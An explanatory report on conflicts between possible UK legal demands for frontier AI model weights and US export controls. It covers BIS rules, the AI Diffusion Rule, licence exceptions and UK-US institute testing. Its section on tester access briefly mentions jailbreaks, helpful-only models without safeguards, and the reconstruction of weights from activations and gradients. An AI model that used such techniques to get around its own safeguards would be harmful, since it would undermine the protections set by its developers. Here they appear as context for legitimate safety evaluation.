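# Conflicts between UK demands for AI model weights and US export controls and security interests

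## Model weights, access notices and export licences

The British and American governments could one day place the same AI developer under conflicting legal duties, so that it could not obey one country's law without breaking the other's. In the simplest case, a British public body orders a company in California to hand over a model for safety testing or pay a fine, while the US Commerce Department forbids the company to send that model abroad.

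No British demand for model weights has yet conflicted with US export controls. As of early December 2026, Britain has only proposals for a general law that would let an official demand them. In June 2026, however, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, to get a licence before giving two of its newest models to any foreign person. The department lifted the restriction at the end of the month (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). American companies make almost all the frontier models (the most capable ones of their day) that Britain would want to test, so a British order would nearly always go to a company that answers first to the US government.

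### What a copy of the weights is

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well. To run the model, a computer converts a user's input into numbers and passes them through the weights, layer after layer. The program that does this arithmetic is short by comparison and fairly standard, so anyone who has the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model without the developer's help, and can alter it by training it further.

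The leading American developers do not publish the size of their best models, but it can be roughly estimated from models whose weights are public. The largest of these have about a trillion weights or more, and each weight usually takes up one or two bytes, which makes a file of one or two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a ten-gigabit connection can transfer two terabytes in under half an hour. Producing the weights takes thousands of specialised chips and months of work.

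Nothing in an ordinary weights file ties it to the company that made it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A copy under guard in a government building is a much smaller risk than one on the open internet, but the developer still cannot switch it off or be sure that the holder has deleted every duplicate. A developer can disable a model that stays on its own servers. Khawam recounts that when the June restriction arrived, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers worldwide, which would not have affected a copy running in London.

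### How deep a tester can go

"Access" to a model can take several forms, and some let a tester learn more than others. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses terms from software testing to describe them. Black-box access means seeing only a model's inputs and outputs, white-box access means seeing everything, and grey-box access covers the range between. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides these categories into specific permissions.

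The shallowest form of access is the ordinary interface that customers use. A tester sends prompts, either manually or automatically, and reads the replies. This is enough to find some dangerous abilities and some "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. But the replies depend on both the model and its safeguards, so if the model does not explain how to grow a pathogen, the tester cannot easily tell whether it cannot do so or has been trained to refuse. Limits on the number of queries may also leave too few replies for reliable statistics.

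A developer can remove much of that doubt by taking the safeguards off. It switches off the classifiers, which are separate filters that screen prompts and answers, and supplies a "helpful-only" version of the model that has not been trained to refuse. The tester then gets closer to the model's real upper limit. Seeing the raw chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before its answer, also helps the tester tell a refusal from a failure. Charnock and colleagues still class all this as black-box access, since the tester sees no internals. They also warn that a malicious tester could use a helpful-only model to assist with a cyberattack.

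Fine-tuning access lets a tester change the model by training it further on data they choose. This can bring out harmful behaviour that prompting does not reveal, and it gives a firmer estimate of the worst the model could do. Access to log-probabilities, the model's scores for each possible next word, is at about the same level. A tester can use them to estimate how often the model would give a certain answer without sampling it thousands of times. The developer loses some secrecy, because an outsider can use the same scores to work out parts of the model's design, such as the width of its layers.

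With deeper access, the tester can inspect the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while working on a prompt. A tester can build a detector for the pattern that accompanies a behaviour such as lying, or change the activations midway and see how the answer changes. These methods have exposed dangerous capabilities that tests of input and output missed.

The tester can do all of this without holding the file, by sending instructions to the developer's servers, which run the analysis and return the results. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* calls this "de facto white-box" access, where the tester may run any process on the model but not copy its parameters. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) uses the same category. However, Charnock and colleagues warn that someone with enough activations and gradients (the signals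 that steer training) may be able to reconstruct parts of the model, perhaps even weights.

The last option is a custody copy, in which a British body holds the weights on machines it controls. Its testers can do everything described so far without asking permission and without the developer watching, for as long as they keep the file. Two of the attractions seem real. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argued that only governments can run evaluations bearing on national security, because these draw on very sensitive knowledge. A tester with classified material on nerve agents may well prefer not to type it into a company's server. Testers also need the same version of a model to repeat an experiment, and the developer may have since replaced it. However, the British body would have to find the chips and engineers to run the model, and would have to protect the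 file from theft.

Terms such as "white-box access" are risky in a legal demand because their definitions vary. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) both include access to the weights. Charnock and colleagues define white-box access as access to activations, gradients and unrestricted fine-tuning, and say that a developer can offer it without releasing the parameters. An order for "white-box access" therefore might or might not require the developer to hand over the weights. For a conflict with export law, the distinction between a custody copy and hosted access matters more. Under hosted access, the model stays on servers that the developer owns or rents, however extensive the tester's permissions are.

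Testers also need time and background information, which Charnock and colleagues treat separately from depth of access. Time is often the scarcer of the two. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Britain's testers had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Asking for access and ordering it

Those testers work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. AISI describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It tests leading models before and after release, using access that companies give voluntarily. In the institute's 2023 founding paper, the UK government said that it was not a regulator and would not be responsible for decisions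 to release models. The government also acknowledged that the institute's work would depend on access. At that point the leading companies had only pledged access, and they had made that pledge to the institute's predecessor.

Three years on, the legal position is the same. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on companies' goodwill, and changing that would take legislation. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that outside testers in general also get access only at the developer's discretion, and that access to model internals is still rare.

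An access notice, as used here, would replace the request with a legal demand, backed by penalties, that a developer give a UK public body access to a model. Its effect would depend largely on how Parliament wrote the power. A notice that a company could satisfy with hosted access would be far milder than one that required a custody copy. The statute would also have to address cases where a company argues in its defence that another country's law forbids it to comply.

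### How export licensing works

The US law most likely to forbid sending model weights to the UK is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces these rules, which cover civilian goods and "dual-use" goods that also have military uses. They apply to software and technical knowledge as well as physical objects. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists 29 steps, but a company sending a model abroad can reduce them to a handful of questions.

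The company first determines whether the rules cover the item. Technology and software that are already publicly available mostly fall outside them, but weights that a developer keeps secret do not qualify for this exclusion. The company then classifies the item using the Commerce Control List, either by itself or by asking BIS. If it misclassifies the item, it still needs any licence the rules require. Items that the rules cover but the list omits fall into a residual class called EAR99.

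Each entry on the list gives reasons for control, such as national security, and the company next looks up those reasons against the destination in a table called the Country Chart. An X means the company needs a licence for that country, unless an exception applies. Even without an X, the company must check who will receive the item and how they will use it, because BIS bars some recipients and restricts some uses whatever the item's class.

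If a licence requirement applies, the company looks for a licence exception, which allows the export without an individual licence when the exporter meets stated conditions. These conditions depend on the item, the country, the user and the use. An exception can remove a licence requirement that comes from the list and the chart, but generally not one that BIS has imposed for a particular user or use. If the company finds no exception, it must apply to BIS for a licence and must not export unless BIS grants one.

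BIS states that licence requirements depend solely on the item's classification, its destination, its user and use, and the conduct of US persons. A British order for model weights would therefore not affect whether a licence is required, although it might well influence an official deciding whether to grant one.

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines "export" broadly, as sending an item out of the United States in any manner. Uploading a controlled model to a server in Bristol is therefore an export, as is carrying it abroad on a drive. The definition also includes the deemed export, which is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that machines run. According to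 BIS's *Deemed Exports*, it also does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents and certain people with protected status.

Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), a conversation or a look at something that reveals the technology can count as a release, even if no files are transferred. A British tester who flew to San Francisco to study a controlled model in its developer's office might therefore receive an export even if nothing left the building. This depends on whether weights count as technology, source code or neither.

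US export controls still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* (2016) defines a re-export as a shipment of a covered item from one foreign country to another. It also defines a deemed re-export, which is the release of technology or source code in one foreign country to a national of another foreign country. If AISI held a custody copy of a controlled model, sending it to a partner institute in Paris would be a re-export, and letting an Indian colleague in London examine it could be a deemed re-export. BIS can also require a licence for a transfer within a country, for example from AISI to a British intelligence agency. A licence to send weights to Britain would therefore not cover everything that Britain might later want to do with them.

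BIS can require a single company to get a licence for certain exports by sending it an is-informed letter, without writing a general rule. In its guidance to industry, BIS (2024) explains that each letter must specify the items or activities it covers, how BIS will judge applications and how to apply. Ignoring a letter carries the same administrative or criminal penalties as breaching any other licence requirement.

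The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic took this form. The letter also treated remote use of a model as requiring a licence. But BIS had for years advised that using software on someone else's server is not an export, as the law firm Mayer Brown explained in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). If the government's newer reading holds, export law can apply to hosted access even when the model file is not moved.

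### Prohibition, request and pressure

American officials can use export law or other means to keep a model from British testers, and a company's options depend on which they use.

A legal prohibition, such as an is-informed letter or a refused licence, binds the company and carries penalties for violations. The company can cite it when a British official demands the model, and people it harms can challenge it in court. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the June letter within weeks, arguing among other things that the letter exceeded the government's powers.

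An informal request carries no penalty. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. When the administration changed its mind, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described developers as free to share models early without running afoul of the administration. This wording suggests that they had worried more about official displeasure than prosecution. A company that received an access notice while such a request was in place could not cite American law as a reason to refuse. It would have to weigh a British fine against the displeasure of the US government, which can also send it an is-informed letter.

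Diplomatic or trade pressure targets the British government instead. American officials might threaten tariffs, or withhold cooperation on something Britain values more than model testing, until ministers withdraw the notice. They pressed Britain in 2025 over an order to Apple about encrypted data. The AI company may lobby for such pressure, but British ministers decide whether to give way. If they do, the company never has to choose between the two countries' laws.

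## How US export law treated software and model weights up to 2025

Until January 2025, the Commerce Control List had no entry for model weights. A developer that wanted to send a model to London had to apply definitions that BIS had written for blueprints and ordinary programs, and would usually have found that it needed no licence. That month BIS published a rule requiring a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, but four months later it announced that it would not enforce the rule.

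### Where weights fit in the older definitions

The EAR divide the items they cover into commodities, software and technology. Software consists of programs, which are sequences of instructions that a computer can run directly or after conversion. Technology is information needed to develop, produce, use or repair an item, whether in a drawing, a manual or an engineer's spoken advice.

Weights do not fit neatly into the categories of software or technology. A weights file contains no instructions, which counts against calling it software, but programs often come with data they need to run, and exporters do not usually classify that data separately. The argument for calling weights technology is that they are the information a person would need to reproduce the model. The classification matters when foreign visitors are given access to weights in the United States, because the deemed export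 rule does not cover object code. A developer in California could export weights by giving a British visitor access to the file if weights are technology, but only by sending them abroad if they are more like object code.

Even on the first view, a visitor does not receive a controlled item just by being near it, because an inspection counts as a release only if it reveals the technology. Someone who watches a model answer questions learns what it can do but almost nothing about its trillion or so weights. In practice, releasing the weights would mean letting the visitor copy the file, or enough of it to be useful.

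The exclusion for published material covers technology and software that the public can obtain without restrictions on passing it on. A free download from an open website is enough. Open-weight models, whose developers post the weights for anyone to download, therefore need no export licence. The material must already be published, so a model that a company plans to post next month does not yet qualify. Giving a confidential copy to one government does not count as publication.

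A closed model therefore remained subject to the EAR, but before 2025 this had little effect on shipments to Britain. Unless a model's contents matched an entry on the Commerce Control List, it fell into the residual class EAR99. An exporter can send EAR99 items to most countries without a licence if the recipient and the use raise no concerns.

### Using software on someone else's server

BIS (2009) first considered cloud computing when an enquirer asked whether selling computing power over the internet was an export. BIS replied that the service was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. The provider also did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. The regulations would still apply to any controlled software or unpublished technical manuals that the provider sent the customer to make the service work. Separate restrictions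 on Americans who knowingly assist foreign missile or chemical and biological weapons programmes would apply to the service itself. BIS warned that different facts might lead to different obligations.

The customers in that enquiry ran their own programs on rented machines, whereas people who use a chatbot run the provider's program. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) deals with a situation closer to the chatbot's, an online shop whose customers used all the features of an application without downloading it. The enquirer also asked about foreign government customers who would use encryption software subject to special restrictions. BIS reasoned that a foreign user sends data to the American server and gets processed data back, so no software is exported and there is no basis for requiring a licence, even when the user is a government. It added that the arrangement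 might still involve an export of technology.

In January 2011, between these two opinions, BIS addressed the use of foreign staff to maintain a cloud provider's servers. According to the lawyer DeButts (2014), BIS did not regard their work as a deemed export of the customers' content on those servers. But if the same staff gained access to other controlled software or technology, the provider might need a licence.

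The opinions, applied to AI, let British officials use an American model on an American server without an export licence. According to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS's long-standing position applied when the foreign user could not download the software and did not receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. A tester who types prompts and reads answers meets these conditions.

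Deeper hosted access is harder to classify. A tester who receives activations and gradients gets much more than a processed answer, and Charnock and colleagues warned that this may be enough to reconstruct part of the weights. If weights are technology, the developer could then be exporting them a little at a time. None of the three opinions addressed such access, and BIS's 2014 remark about a possible export of technology leaves open whether it would count as one. The opinions were also only BIS's interpretation of its own regulations, and BIS departed from that interpretation in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

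### The 2018 Act and emerging technologies

BIS's present powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act authorises the president to regulate exports of technologies and other items and directs the Commerce Department to carry out most of the work, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

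The Act also told the administration to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security but not yet controlled. Officials from several departments must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect American research, and whether controls would slow the technology's spread. The public must be given a chance to comment. Once officials identify a technology, Commerce must require a licence for exports to countries under an American embargo, including an arms embargo, and may impose further controls.

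In November 2018 BIS published a list of fourteen fields it was considering for export controls, including artificial intelligence and machine learning. It then introduced very few controls on AI software. The best-known came in January 2020 and covered a narrow kind of program, used to train neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images. It applied to exports to every country except Canada, including Britain. BIS did not control general-purpose models for another five years, although it had the power to do so.

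### Exemptions for the British government

BIS allows many exports to friendly governments through a licence exception called GOV. *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, in the official online code (eCFR), sets out its terms. As of June 2026, the exception covered "all items" sent to a civilian or military agency of a cooperating government, for that agency's official use, within the territory of any cooperating government. The cooperating governments are those in a country group that includes Britain, Singapore and Taiwan.

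AISI is part of a British government department, so it meets the definition fairly easily. "Items" in the EAR means commodities, software and technology, so the uncertain classification of weights does not matter here. A British agency also does not have to promise any particular storage standard.

Exporters cannot use GOV for the most sensitive military technologies, certain encryption and cybersecurity items, goods controlled to prevent nuclear proliferation, some thermal-imaging technology, or items on a list in a separate section, which are mainly firearms and police equipment. None of these exclusions mentions model weights. A developer would still have to check that its package contained no excluded encryption or cybersecurity software, because a model sent to a tester may come with tools for running and securing it.

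The wording of GOV also requires the developer to consign the item to the government agency and the agency to use it officially. If AISI kept its copy on a university's supercomputer, or gave it to a private contractor to run, the developer would need a legal opinion on whether the exception still applied. Like other exceptions, GOV leaves controls on particular users and uses in place, because under BIS's *License Exceptions*, exceptions apply to only four of the regulations' ten general prohibitions.

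The United States further eased controls on exports to Britain in 2024, as part of AUKUS, its defence partnership with Britain and Australia. In April BIS removed most of the Country Chart's licence requirements for exports to Britain and Australia, which gave them nearly the same treatment as Canada. In September a State Department exemption took effect under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the separate rules for defence goods and technical data. It lets approved companies and government bodies in the three countries trade most of these goods and data without a licence, but excludes a list of technologies.

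Neither change had much effect on model weights. In 2024 there was no licence requirement on them for BIS to remove. The defence exemption applies only to items on the US Munitions List, which does not cover general commercial models, although it might cover a version built for a weapons system. When BIS began to control weights in 2025, it wrote a worldwide licence requirement directly into the regulations, separate from the chart entries it had removed for Britain nine months earlier.

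### What the AI Diffusion Rule controlled

BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of its provisions dealt with exports of advanced chips, but it also added an entry for model weights, numbered 4E091, to the control list. This entry classified weights as technology, at least while it lasted. The E in its number denotes technology, and a provision on classification requests also uses that word for what the entry covers, as shown in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archive's copy of most of the regulatory text.

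The entry covered the weights of closed models whose training took 10^26 operations or more. An operation here is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Developers often estimate the total as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, among the largest open-weight models of 2024, has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

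6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25.

That is just under 40% of the threshold. A model with a trillion weights would have reached it after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Very few models were that large in early 2025, and BIS was mostly writing rules for the next generation of models.

The threshold could also rise. A note to the entry exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the best published one, judged by widely used benchmarks. This was meant to avoid controlling American models that were no better than ones anyone could download. But because the note counted operations, it would have worked badly when open models became more efficient. By the same formula, the Chinese company DeepSeek needed about 3 × 10^24 operations to train V3, which it published in December 2024. An American developer that had used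 2 × 10^26 operations on a model no better than V3 could arguably still have needed a licence. Companies could ask BIS to confirm that a model fell below the threshold.

For models above the threshold, the rule required a licence for exports, re-exports and transfers within a country, for all destinations. For deemed exports, the requirement did not apply to permanent staff of organisations headquartered in the United States or listed allies, including Britain. An American developer could therefore let its own foreign engineers work with the weights without a licence. Read literally, the same provision would have covered a permanent AISI employee visiting California, and an Indian citizen on AISI's permanent staff in London.

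BIS used a "foreign direct product" provision to extend the control to weights above the threshold that a foreign facility had produced using controlled chips or computers. The provision would have covered weights from almost any foreign data centre able to train such a model, since the best training chips are American designs. A British company that trained a very large model in Britain on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence, or an exception, to give the weights to AISI, even within Britain. Fine-tuning or compressing the weights abroad would not have released them from the control.

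Developers could still publish model weights openly without a licence, and the rule's security guidelines for data centres ended by stating that nothing in them prevented intentional publication. A developer could therefore post a powerful model online for anyone to download, but needed authorisation to send the same file privately to an ally. This anomaly follows from the older exclusion for published material. BIS may have tolerated it because the companies with the strongest models had commercial reasons not to give them away.

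The rule also did not restrict hosted access. In the same guidelines, BIS noted that operators could let customers use models through an interface, and that this would become prohibited only if the government placed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. The rule would not have affected British testers who used a model on its developer's servers.

### Why BIS wanted the control

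BIS gave its reasons in the rule's preamble, which FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reproduces. BIS cited an assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that AI models could enable advanced military uses, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. One of its examples was a model trained on chemical or biological data that gives protocols and troubleshooting help to someone not trained to design a weapon. BIS also acknowledged that such models could benefit medicine, education and food production if trustworthy organisations held them in secure conditions.

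US export controls had economic and political motives as well as security ones. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warned against moving AI technology offshore and expressed hope that the world's AI would run "on American rails".

These reasons make a good case for keeping weights away from hostile states and criminals, but they do not by themselves explain why a shipment to London should need permission. The most likely explanation is that BIS wanted legal authority over every copy, including those in allied countries, because a file that leaves the United States can be copied and sent on. BIS could then exempt allies from applying for licences, on conditions it chose.

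### Could a developer have sent AISI a copy in mid-2025?

Suppose BIS had enforced the rule from 15 May 2025, when companies were due to start complying with most of it. In June a developer in San Francisco finishes a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, keeps the weights secret and agrees to give AISI a custody copy in London. No published model scores close to it on benchmarks. Entry 4E091 covers the weights, and because the licence requirement applies worldwide, the developer needs a licence unless it can use an exception.

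The rule created a new license exception, whose official text is in eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*. It allowed a developer to send controlled weights to an entity if it or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in the United States or one of eighteen listed allies: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. The recipient could not be located in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and the facility that stored the weights had to meet security standards.

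AISI was plainly in an eligible country, and the better reading is that it was also an "entity" covered by AIA, though BIS did not say so explicitly. The rule's references to headquarters and parents could be read as limiting AIA to businesses, since government departments do not usually have parent companies. But BIS used "entity" for public bodies elsewhere in the rule, where its guidelines for data centres referred to "military and intelligence entities" and to people who work for "a government entity" of Macau. BIS also put no private-sector limit on AIA, although it restricted another exception in the same rule, for chip manufacturing, to "private sector end users", a term it defined to exclude firms controlled by foreign governments.

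The storage standards would have been the more practical obstacle. A facility had to meet the security requirements that the US government sets for cloud services handling its most sensitive unclassified data, and an assessor accredited by FedRAMP, the American programme, had to confirm this every year. The building needed either constant guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a fifteen-minute response, and its server areas could have no windows. The operator had to vet staff and run a programme against insider threats. A British government data centre might well have been just as secure, but it would still have needed the assessor's confirmation.

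One requirement would have restricted the testing itself. The weights had to stay on dedicated devices, and the operator had to limit how fast data could leave through every interface to them. Where an interface was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, users could reach the model only through a narrow, well-defined interface, such as one for querying or fine-tuning it. Extracting a two-terabyte file in six months requires about 130 kilobytes a second. A model with 100 layers, each 16,000 numbers wide, produces over three megabytes of activations per token at two bytes per number, so sending out the activations for one token at that rate would take about 25 seconds. Researchers could have run much of their analysis inside the secure system and taken out only the results, but a custody copy under these terms would still have given AISI less freedom than holding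 the weights usually does.

In June 2025 AISI might not have had to meet the standards yet. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) said that some exceptions were available immediately, but that nobody had to comply with the three paragraphs containing the storage standards until January 2026. That suggests AISI could have received the copy first and brought its facility up to standard afterwards. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* was stricter, advising that exporters had to make sure the security measures were in place before using the exception. Its summary of the conditions is closer to the exception's wording, and a cautious developer would probably have followed it.

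The older exception, GOV, gave the developer an easier route. The rule restricted GOV for model weights only for exports to certain countries of concern and to organisations with headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and Britain was not one of those countries. BIS dealt with GOV expressly in that provision, so it is hard to argue that the agency overlooked the exception. A developer could therefore have sent the weights to AISI, for its official use in Britain, without meeting any of the AIA storage standards.

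On this reading, GOV would also have allowed developers to send weights to the government of Singapore, which is odd because Singapore was not on the rule's list of allies and BIS would normally have refused a licence to send weights to a Singaporean company. Perhaps BIS trusted governments more than companies, or perhaps it had not worked through every combination. No developer ever had to test the question. Under the text as it stood, though, the developer in the example could very probably have sent AISI a copy without a licence, under GOV and possibly also under AIA. Neither exception depended on whether AISI had asked for the weights or a British law had demanded them.

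The copy in London would have remained subject to US export controls. AISI could probably have shared it with a British intelligence agency or a French government institute, since both would be agencies of cooperating governments. Sending it to an institute in India would have required an American licence, and BIS would have applied a presumption of refusal. If neither exception had applied, the developer would have needed a licence to supply AISI itself. The rule set no presumption for or against licences to send weights to allied recipients, although it promised favourable treatment for applications to send them chips.

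### Suspension and repeal

The rule never operated as BIS had designed it. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the compliance duties began, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced that it had told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule. It called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised a replacement. Industry and American allies had protested against the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

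Many people described this as a repeal, and the department's own wording contributed to that. GAO found two versions of the announcement, one saying that Commerce had "announced" a rescission and the other that it had "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until it finished. In its May 2026 decision, GAO accepted that the rule was still legally in effect. It also concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which federal law required Commerce to submit to Congress before it could take effect.

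For a time, exporters faced a control on weights that was still law but that the responsible agency had promised not to enforce. The promise had limits, at least for chips. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 saying a 2023 licence requirement still applied to Chinese-owned companies abroad, even though the Diffusion Rule had moved it to a different section. There was no such earlier control on weights.

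BIS was slow to repeal the Diffusion Rule. It submitted a final rule for White House review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda had described the plan as rescinding "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and introducing a more streamlined framework. In early August the official code still contained the AIA exception, including its paragraph on model weights. A general control on advanced weights was therefore still in the regulations when BIS restricted Anthropic's models in June, but BIS chose to use an is-informed letter to one company.

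An interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including entry 4E091 and several licence exceptions, Morrison Foerster reports. Wiley's briefing also describes it as formalising the rescission. BIS kept the exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made advanced chips. The repeal was a secondary part of the interim rule, which BIS (2026) presented as a way to stop restricted foreign companies from using American chips remotely through data centres in third countries. None of the four changes that Morrison Foerster lists replaces the old control on model weights. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the rule. For now, the regulations have no entry that classes weights as technology, so developers must again decide for themselves how to classify their weights.

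## The partnership between the British and American AI institutes

Export law caused AISI little trouble in its early years. The institute tested American models with their developers' consent and, as far as published accounts show, never took a copy of closed weights. Two memoranda between the governments, from 2024 and 2025, supported this work, and each institute also made its own agreements with developers. The published terms do not require anyone to give Britain a model.

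Britain launched AISI at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the United States announced its own AI Safety Institute the same month. The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, reported that by June 2024 AISI was understood to have received models only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory.

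### The 2024 memorandum

Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, test at least one publicly accessible model together, collaborate on research and explore staff exchanges. They also intended to share information "across the breadth of their activities".

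The memorandum is almost certainly not legally binding, although the summary does not say whether it is. British governments conventionally use memoranda of understanding for arrangements they do not mean to be enforceable, and the summary describes what the institutes "intend" to do. Donelan used the same wording two weeks later in a written statement to MPs, the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024).

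The promise to share information is also subject to national laws, regulations and contracts. US export controls therefore apply to anything the American institute sends to London. So does the Trade Secrets Act, which forbids federal officials to disclose a company's confidential business information unless the law authorises it. Developers can also restrict sharing by contract. If OpenAI gave the American institute a model on condition that it did not share the details, the institute could withhold them from AISI and still comply with the memorandum.

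The summary does not mention weights or explain how AISI should protect confidential information it receives from the American side, or whether it could pass that information to a British intelligence agency or a third country. The full memorandum may cover these points, but a developer's contract could still restrict what either institute shares. The UK government's *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024) describes sharing technical research and "vital information about the capabilities and risks" of models. A tester can share such information without sharing the model.

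### The joint tests of late 2024

The institutes first used the memorandum publicly in June 2024. Anthropic had let AISI test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and AISI shared its results with the American institute, according to a company statement quoted by the government technology news site MeriTalk. AISI probably had only shallow access. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, inferred this from Anthropic's account of its own testing, which said the methods for getting the model to answer without refusing were internal. The inference is suggestive at best because it relies on what Anthropic left out.

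At that time the American institute had no access agreements of its own. It signed its first in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the agreements as a framework for receiving major new models before and after their public release. The institute also planned to work closely with AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

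The two institutes then ran joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. They published a technical report on each model, both under the main title *US AISI and UK AISI Joint Pre-Deployment Test*. The Claude report (2024) covers biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The o1 report leaves out safeguards.

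Although the testing was called joint, each institute ran its own tests, and they worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. Staff tried their tests on a small set of tasks, fixed problems that might make the model look weaker than it was, and then ran the full set. Both institutes gave the developer their initial findings before release. AISI chose not to publish its biology results for Claude, and the report does not make clear whether the American institute saw them.

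For many of the tests, the institutes turned the model into an agent, which can use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. Their program sent the model a description of the task and the available tools. The model replied with a proposed action, and the program carried it out in an isolated virtual computer and added the result to the next prompt. This cycle continued until the model finished or ran out of time. The institutes needed only black-box access to a model on the developer's own servers for this, and under BIS's 2014 advice such use was not an export.

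OpenAI supplied an early version of o1 without the full set of safeguards planned for release. This version had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so the testers adapted their agents to it. They had limited time with the models in both exercises, and warned that users with more time would probably get better results from them.

The o1 results show why a second tester can be useful. The American institute used 40 public hacking challenges, and o1 solved 45% of them in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best older model. AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them privately developed. O1 solved 79% of the challenges that AISI rated at the level of a technical non-expert, while the best older model solved 90%. A government that saw only the American figures would have thought o1 was better at hacking than the older models, which the British figures give reason to doubt.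 The sets were small, though, and some of the difference may come from the choice of tasks. The American institute could also offer outside expertise, since specialists from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency read transcripts of its tests.

Neither institute could block a release. Both reports also warn readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether a model is safe or fit to release.

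In October and November 2024, the institutes ran three standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with Singapore's institute, fulfilling the memorandum's promise to test a public model. NIST published an account of the exercise, which was meant more to teach the institutes how to test together than to produce new findings about the model. Meta had already published the weights, so AISI could have held its own copy without an American licence.

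### What AISI has received since

Published information about the UK AI Security Institute's later access is patchy. The institute says it focuses on testing systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* states that the two sides might expand OpenAI's partnership with the institute and develop a new programme for sharing technical information. They described the memorandum as "voluntary, not legally binding".

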